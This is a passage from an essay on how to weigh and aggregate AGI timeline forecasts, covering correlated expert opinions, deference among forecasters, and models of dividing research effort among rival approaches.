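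A small camp can therefore deserve more weight than a large one. Suppose the errors of any two of the 20 forecasters who expect AGI by 2035 have a correlation of 0.5, and those of any two of the five who expect it after 2050 have a correlation of 0.1. The larger camp then counts as 1.9 independent opinions and the smaller as 3.6. If individuals in both camps are equally accurate, and the two camps' errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average of their dates gives the larger camp 35% of the weight. Weighting every forecaster equally would give it 80%.

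*r* is hard to estimate. Agreement alone doesn't reveal it, since forecasters may agree because they are all correct. It depends on whether their errors go in the same direction, which nobody can yet check for AGI dates. Records from other fields suggest that large crowds add little over small ones. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) finds that averages of professional economic forecasts improve as the group grows, but the gains shrink quickly. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* concludes that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile, though it notes that agreement among experts varies a lot by field.

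### Whom people followed in 2022

In October 2022, Sam Clarke warned in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* that few people who quoted a timeline had worked one out for themselves. He suspected that nearly all the dates came from about ten people, but that everyone was treating everyone else's as independent impressions. This would make people too confident and lead groups of friends to settle on similar dates for no good reason.

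Clarke invited readers to rank, in a survey, the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines, and 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two overlapping online communities, answered. They most often named themselves or Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as often as anyone else. The next most common answers were Daniel Kokotajlo, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Counting first choices more than third choices changed the order but not the overall pattern.

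Clarke and a colleague then grouped people whose views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster, along with Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computing power AGI would need by comparison with brains and evolution. Yudkowsky and his institute, MIRI, formed another cluster, and Kokotajlo had his own. Someone who heard similar dates from Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano would therefore have much less evidence than three independent opinions would provide.

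The survey has serious limits. Respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent even the two forums' users. They named people but didn't say how much weight they gave them. The line between deferring and thinking for oneself was vague, and some may have preferred to say they thought for themselves. One respondent later admitted they had probably been too eager to claim an independent view, when much of it came from being around people with similar beliefs.

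The answers also predate ChatGPT, so they don't show whom people follow now. Cotra herself has since said that she defers heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, and to engineers there and at METR, because they have more hands-on experience with the latest AI. Scott Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project. Counting Cotra and Greenblatt, or Alexander and the Project, as separate voices would therefore partly count the same opinion twice.

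### Reporting two numbers

Clarke proposes that people say whom they defer to and how. For example, someone might say that they adopted Cotra's date because she seemed to have thought about it most, or that they put their own numbers into her model after thinking for half an hour. Forecasters who have done more work of their own can give two numbers, one for their independent impression and one for their all-things-considered view.

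Suppose Rosa and three colleagues, each reasoning on their own, estimate the chance of AGI by 2035. Rosa arrives at 80% and each colleague at 20%, so the average of the four estimates is 35%. But suppose Rosa publishes first, and each colleague moves halfway toward her estimate and reports 50%.

| | Rosa | Each of three colleagues | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent impressions | 80% | 20% | 35% |
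| Published numbers | 80% | 50% | 57.5% |

A reader who takes the published numbers for independent impressions arrives at 57.5%. Rosa's reasoning then has 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%, because it also makes up half of each colleague's number. Rosa can make the same mistake if she takes her colleagues' 50% as their own reasoning. She will then move only to 57.5%, partly because their numbers already include her opinion. A forecaster with a long timeline could mislead a group in the same way if the 20% and 80% were swapped.

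*Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) models this situation with a network of experts who see some of each other's forecasts and update before they report to a decision-maker. The decision-maker's problem is much easier if the experts also report their original forecasts. In Rosa's case, a reader who had both numbers from each colleague could average the impressions and get 35%.

Greenblatt takes a similar approach in a comment on Ord's 2026 essay. He gives about a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development in less than two and a half years, and 50% in less than five. To avoid deference cascades, he usually states probabilities closer to what he would believe without deferring to others. Taking other people's views into account makes his distribution a bit wider and its median slightly later, though it also raises his probability for very short timelines. He thinks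 the difference is small, so a reader can average his stated numbers with other forecasts almost as they are.

Greenblatt adds that he can't fully separate the two views, because he formed his own by talking to many people. Other commenters on Clarke's post had the same difficulty. One warned that listeners who hear technical reasons for a date may think they have judged the reasons when they have only trusted the speaker. Reporting two numbers removes the double counting that comes from copying, but it doesn't reduce the correlation that comes from shared evidence. People who had learned the same arguments would still make some of the same mistakes, even if everyone reported an honest independent impression.

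### Do followers add any evidence?

Kelly thinks that the number of people who hold an opinion is weak evidence for it unless they reached it independently. Goldman advises novices to check how many experts agree, but he gives the extreme case of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. They would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion.

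Other philosophers think this dismisses followers too quickly. David Coady points out that people may have good reasons for choosing whom to follow, and then their choice is some evidence that the person is reliable. Lackey argues in a 2013 essay that people can depend on someone else's opinion and still use their own judgement, by checking that the person deserves trust and watching for signs of error. She thinks the agreement of such people can be additional evidence even though their beliefs aren't independent.

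The two sides are mostly describing different kinds of followers. Suppose a careful reader endorses 90% of the sound arguments she checks and 60% of the unsound ones. Her endorsement multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, while an endorsement from a follower who endorses everything leaves the odds unchanged. The careful reader rejects 10% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones, so her refusal to endorse an argument divides the odds by four. One refusal from such a reader therefore outweighs three endorsements, and anyone who counts a forecaster's supporters also needs to know how many people checked the argument and didn't endorse it.

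If all ten readers tended to miss the same flaws, ten such endorsements would count for much less than 1.5 multiplied by itself ten times. And when a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance, even a thousand people with good reason to trust her can at most justify adopting her 60%.

*Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* (2026) distinguishes blind deference from mindful deference, which takes serious thought about the subject. On Lackey's view, mindful followers can add some evidence. I think that is right, but each should count as a fraction of an opinion. Most readers can't tell from a published forecast date which kind of follower produced it.

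### Dependence in both camps

People with long timelines sometimes describe the short-timeline camp as a small social circle that repeats its own views. This criticism has some basis, since many people in the camp know each other, follow the same few forecasters, and rely on METR's time-horizon measurements and on models in which AI speeds up AI research. If time horizons are a poor guide to real work, or if the speed-up is much weaker than in those models, many of their forecasts will be too early for the same reason.

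The opinions of long-timeline forecasters may be just as dependent on one another. An economist and a superforecaster who have never met may both start from the steady economic growth of the past century and the slow spread of earlier technologies. If AI is an exception to these patterns, both forecasts will be too late for the same reason. Belonging to different groups doesn't guarantee independence either, since superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

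A forecaster comparing the camps can ask how many members of each would keep roughly the same date if a premise were false. The premise might be that time horizons measure progress toward general ability, for the short camp, or that past growth rates are a good guide to growth with AI, for the long camp. Members whose dates would change together should count as little more than one opinion on that premise, though they may still differ on others. A forecaster who expects AGI by 2030 because of what she has seen while automating hospital paperwork would then add more weight to the short camp's view than another who has extended METR's graph.

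## Why a community may need forecasters who do not move

If forecasters all moved toward their peers as far as conciliationists recommend, many would end up with similar timelines. Each forecaster might be reasonable, but the field could still suffer because nobody would be left to develop the abandoned views. Philosophers of science have studied this problem with models of researchers who choose between rival methods.

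### Twenty chemists and one molecule

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. They all agree that X-rays are more likely to work, so they all use them. But only model-building could have revealed the structure, so they never find it.

Kitcher assumes that a method with *n* people working on it succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the chance that it would succeed with unlimited staff and *k* measures how quickly the probability approaches *p* as people are added. Suppose there are 20 chemists, *p* is 60% for X-rays and 30% for models, *k* is 0.2 for both, and at most one method can work.

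| Chemists using X-rays | Chemists building models | Chance that someone finds the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 58.9% |
| 15 | 5 | 76.0% |
| 12 | 8 | 78.5% |
| 10 | 10 | 77.8% |
| 0 | 20 | 29.5% |

The best split is 12 chemists using X-rays and 8 building models, even though X-rays are twice as promising. The twentieth chemist to use X-rays adds only 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success, while the first to build models adds 5.4.

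Selfish chemists would do almost as well. Suppose they care only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. Some will then leave X-rays for models, where they would have fewer rivals for the prize. With these numbers, they stop switching when 15 are using X-rays and 5 are using models. Kitcher thinks ambition, perseverance and personal loyalties can help a community spread its effort across methods.

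The exact results depend on Kitcher's assumptions. Michael Weisberg reports on the project page *Division of Cognitive Labor* that when he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions in models of this kind, the models behaved in qualitatively different ways. Kitcher also assumes that the chemists will recognise the right answer when they find it, whereas forecasters cannot confirm an AGI date until AGI arrives.

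### Zollman's networks

Kitcher's chemists don't learn from one another as they work. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman asks what happens when researchers share results. In his first example, four medical researchers choose between working on a new treatment and an old, well-understood one. Each works on the one they think is better, so only the two who favor the new treatment, C and D, test it.

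| Researcher | Initial confidence that the new treatment is better | Confidence after seeing both results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 46% |

The new treatment is better, but both tests happen to come out slightly against it. Each such result has a 40% chance if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. Once the four have shared their results, nobody thinks the new treatment is worth testing again, so they never discover their mistake. This happens 16% of the time. If D had seen only her own result, she would have stayed at 56% and run another test.

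Zollman then simulated larger groups. The old option succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, but the agents know only that the new one's rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. They start with random levels of confidence that the new option is better. In each round, every agent tries their preferred option 1,000 times, then updates by Bayes' rule on their own results and those of the agents they are connected to. Zollman ran each network 10,000 times.

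Fully connected groups, in which everyone saw everyone's results, were the fastest to settle on the better option when they found it, but also the most likely to miss it. Agents arranged in a ring, who saw only their two neighbours' results, were slower but more often right. In a ring, a run of bad luck discourages only a few agents, and the others keep testing. Among groups of six, about four times as many agents changed their choice after a disappointing round in the fully connected network as in the most reliable one.

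Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of this research, lists other ways to keep a group exploring. One is to give people unreasonably strong initial opinions, so that a bad result doesn't make them all give up. But any such method also delays agreement, and a group that is both stubborn and poorly connected may not settle on the better option at all. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, also warn that these methods can do harm when they stop scientists from quickly agreeing on a successful theory.

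### How hard the problem has to be

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with different parameter values. With ten agents and a new option that succeeded 51% of the time, the ring's advantage in finding the better option fell below two percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the new option's success rate was 52.5% or higher.

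If the new option succeeds 50.1% of the time, 1,000 trials will produce fewer than 500 successes about 46% of the time, wrongly suggesting that it is worse than the old one. At 52.5%, this happens only about 5% of the time, so the evidence is clear enough that agents don't need protection from unlucky results.

The advantage also shrinks in larger groups. With 100 agents and the original 50.1%, the ring always found the better option, and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds and the connected group took 20. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication helps only when the options are nearly equal, the group is small and each batch of data is small. Even then, they think it is better to let everyone see all the data and have some people keep testing the less promising option.

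AGI forecasting has some of these difficulties, since most new results change a careful forecaster's estimate only a little, and few opinions are independent because forecasters share evidence. But in Zollman's model, people stop getting evidence about the new option when they stop trying it. He notes that passive observers would not have this problem, since they would receive information whatever they believed. Forecasters are mostly passive observers, because companies will keep releasing models and testers will keep measuring them even if every forecaster settles on 2050.

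Forecasters choose some of their evidence, though. Few would start a five-year study of how hospitals adopt AI if they all expected AGI by 2030, and few would pay to measure how much AI speeds up AI research if they all expected AGI after 2060. The models are therefore a better reason to keep several research programmes going than to keep several sets of beliefs.

How much delay a community can accept also depends on the date in dispute. Forecasters have time to settle their disagreements slowly if AGI is 30 years away, but not if it is three years away.

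### Dissent in each direction

When a short timeline still meant 10 to 20 years, people who held one argued that work should start at once because preparing for AGI might take that long. In the Forethought essay, Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, a term Ord didn't understand. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. Ord doesn't say when Dafoe expected AGI, but if everyone had thought the work premature, probably nobody would have started it.

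The early dissenters may have had less influence on other people's timelines. Ord cites an 80,000 Hours chart in which the average Metaculus forecast fell from about 50 years away to about five within a five-year period, but AI improved a great deal over those years, which would have changed many minds anyway.

Among people working to make the arrival of advanced AI go well, short timelines are now closer to the norm. Ord hears them call for work aimed at very short timelines much more often than for work aimed at long ones, and he worries that the community may be betting on an early date instead of hedging against it. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 can remind those making that bet that even by 2035, the United States will have held two more presidential elections, different companies may lead the field, and export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its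 own.

Forecasters with long timelines also have reason to defend slow projects. Ord estimates that another book of his would take about five years to have a real impact, and he gives transformative AI only a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time. The book therefore keeps 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have, although Ord used to think it was too late to write one.

Doubt can also lead people to look for different evidence. Naam compared benchmark trends with companies' figures on how their own staff use AI, which a forecaster who trusted the trends would have had little reason to do.

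One commenter on Ord's essay disagrees that the community is hedging well against early AGI. He thinks many people researching problems other than alignment assume there will be plenty of time, and have no plan for solving those problems if there isn't. If he is right, people with short timelines still have something to contribute to that community.

### The dissenters who were wrong

People tend to remember the dissenters who turned out to be right, but Kitcher discusses one who was right and one who was wrong. In the 1920s and 1930s, the geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift, which geologists later accepted, although physical arguments seemed to rule it out at the time. The chemist Joseph Priestley kept defending phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly gave off, long after nearly all other chemists had abandoned it. Kitcher thinks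 it was no bad thing for chemistry that a few people gave phlogiston every possible chance.

Suppose 20 people each defend a different idea that has a 5% chance of being right. On average, one of them will be right, and the field may gain more from that idea than it loses on the other 19. But all 20, including the one who turns out to be right, should think their own idea is probably wrong.

An assessment of how useful dissent about AGI has been should therefore also count the dissenters' failures, such as Musk's early dates for superhuman AI and Marcus's scepticism about rapid progress in mathematics.

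### A benefit to the group is not evidence

All 20 of Kitcher's chemists, including the eight who build models, can agree that X-rays are twice as promising. Those eight have a good reason to build models without having a reason to expect the models to work. Kitcher distinguishes *pursuing* a theory from *believing* it. He argues that a person who only wants true beliefs would have no reason to pursue the less likely theory. Pursuing it becomes reasonable only when other people are already working on the likelier one.

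Kitcher allows that a community may sometimes need a member to believe the inferior theory, not just pursue it. I don't think that need could justify the belief. If a foundation paid a forecaster to keep defending a forecast of AGI in 2050, the field might benefit, but her salary would not be evidence about when AGI will arrive.

In Zollman's similar example, D should be 46% confident in the new treatment after seeing both results. She could stay at 56% only by ignoring what C found. The group would benefit if she tested the treatment again, and she can do that while being only 46% confident in it. But she would bear the burden of working on what now looks like the worse option, while everyone would share the benefit. In his review, Zollman calls exploration a public good for this reason, and warns that people left to themselves may do too little of it. A funder could solve this problem by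 paying for the test, without asking D to believe anything in particular.

The kind of dissenter a group needs also varies from place to place. Where most people expect AGI by 2030, the group needs someone who says 2050, and elsewhere it may be the reverse. A forecaster who chose her date to meet her group's need might therefore have to change it when she changed jobs, even if nothing about AI had changed. If she wants to keep her original date after hearing from peers, she needs one of the individual arguments for holding firm.

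### Arguing from one number and planning on another

One proposal is for forecasters to argue and work from their independent impressions, but bet and plan on their all-things-considered views. The group would still have dissenters, and no one would have to believe more than the evidence supports. Suppose Lena, reasoning on her own, puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 70%, then lowers it to 45% after taking her peers' views into account. She would keep developing the case for 70%, but use 45% to decide how much to save for retirement.

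The proposal suits research and debate. Lena can improve the model behind her 70%, publish its predictions and answer its critics without claiming to be a better judge than they are. Laboratory experiments on information cascades provide some support. According to Zollman's review, some participants ignored the crowd and acted on their private information, which helped the people who came after them. They helped by revealing that information, and Lena can reveal hers even while she expects the crowd to be right.

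One objection is that this is insincere. If Lena tells a minister that AGI will probably arrive by 2035, she is asserting something she doesn't believe, since her considered probability is below 50%. She can avoid this by saying that her model gives 70% but that she would plan on 45%. But audiences often remember only one number, as happened with *AI 2027*. When Lena has room for only one number and her listeners will act on it, she should give 45%.

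The arrangement may also be hard to sustain. Someone who defends a date every day may come to believe it, or lose the motivation to defend it once she admits that she is probably wrong. Kitcher's ambitious chemists suggest a partial remedy, because a prize can keep people working on a method they think is less promising, though it wouldn't stop them from talking themselves into believing in the method. Lena can check whether she has done this by looking for decisions she would have made differently at 70%. If there are none, she may be reporting 45% without using it.

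The weakest part of the proposal is the advice to *work* from one's independent impression. That advice suits work such as refining a model. But Lena should use 45% when deciding whether to spend five years on a project that will matter only if AGI arrives by 2035, because she would be betting those years on the date. She should also consider what other people are already doing, as Kitcher's eight model-builders would.

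### Choosing work for its leverage

The best project also depends on how much good it would do if AGI comes soon and if it comes late. In his reply to Ord, Greenblatt argues that most people should focus on short timelines because, if AGI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, the danger will be greater, and the world will be easier to plan for, since it will look more like today's. He also expects work aimed at an early date to remain fairly useful if AGI comes late, and more useful than work aimed at a late date would be if AGI comes early.

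Suppose Lena gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving within five years. A year of work aimed at early AGI would do four units of good if AGI arrives by then, and a year of long-term work would do one unit if it arrives later. Ignoring any benefit in the other case, the expected good is 0.25 × 4 = 1 unit for the early-AGI work and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 units for the long-term work. Lena should therefore prepare for early AGI even though she thinks it will probably come later.

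Her timeline still matters, because with these numbers the short-term work is better only if the chance of early AGI is above 20%. Greenblatt himself lists his probability of an early date among his reasons.

Slow projects can have leverage too. In 2009, Ord and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. If Lena's slow project would do two units of good instead of one, the threshold rises from 20% to 33%, and she should choose the slow project at 25%. A colleague who gives early AGI a 15% chance and one who gives it 30% would then both choose the slow project, so nobody could tell from their work which has the shorter timeline.
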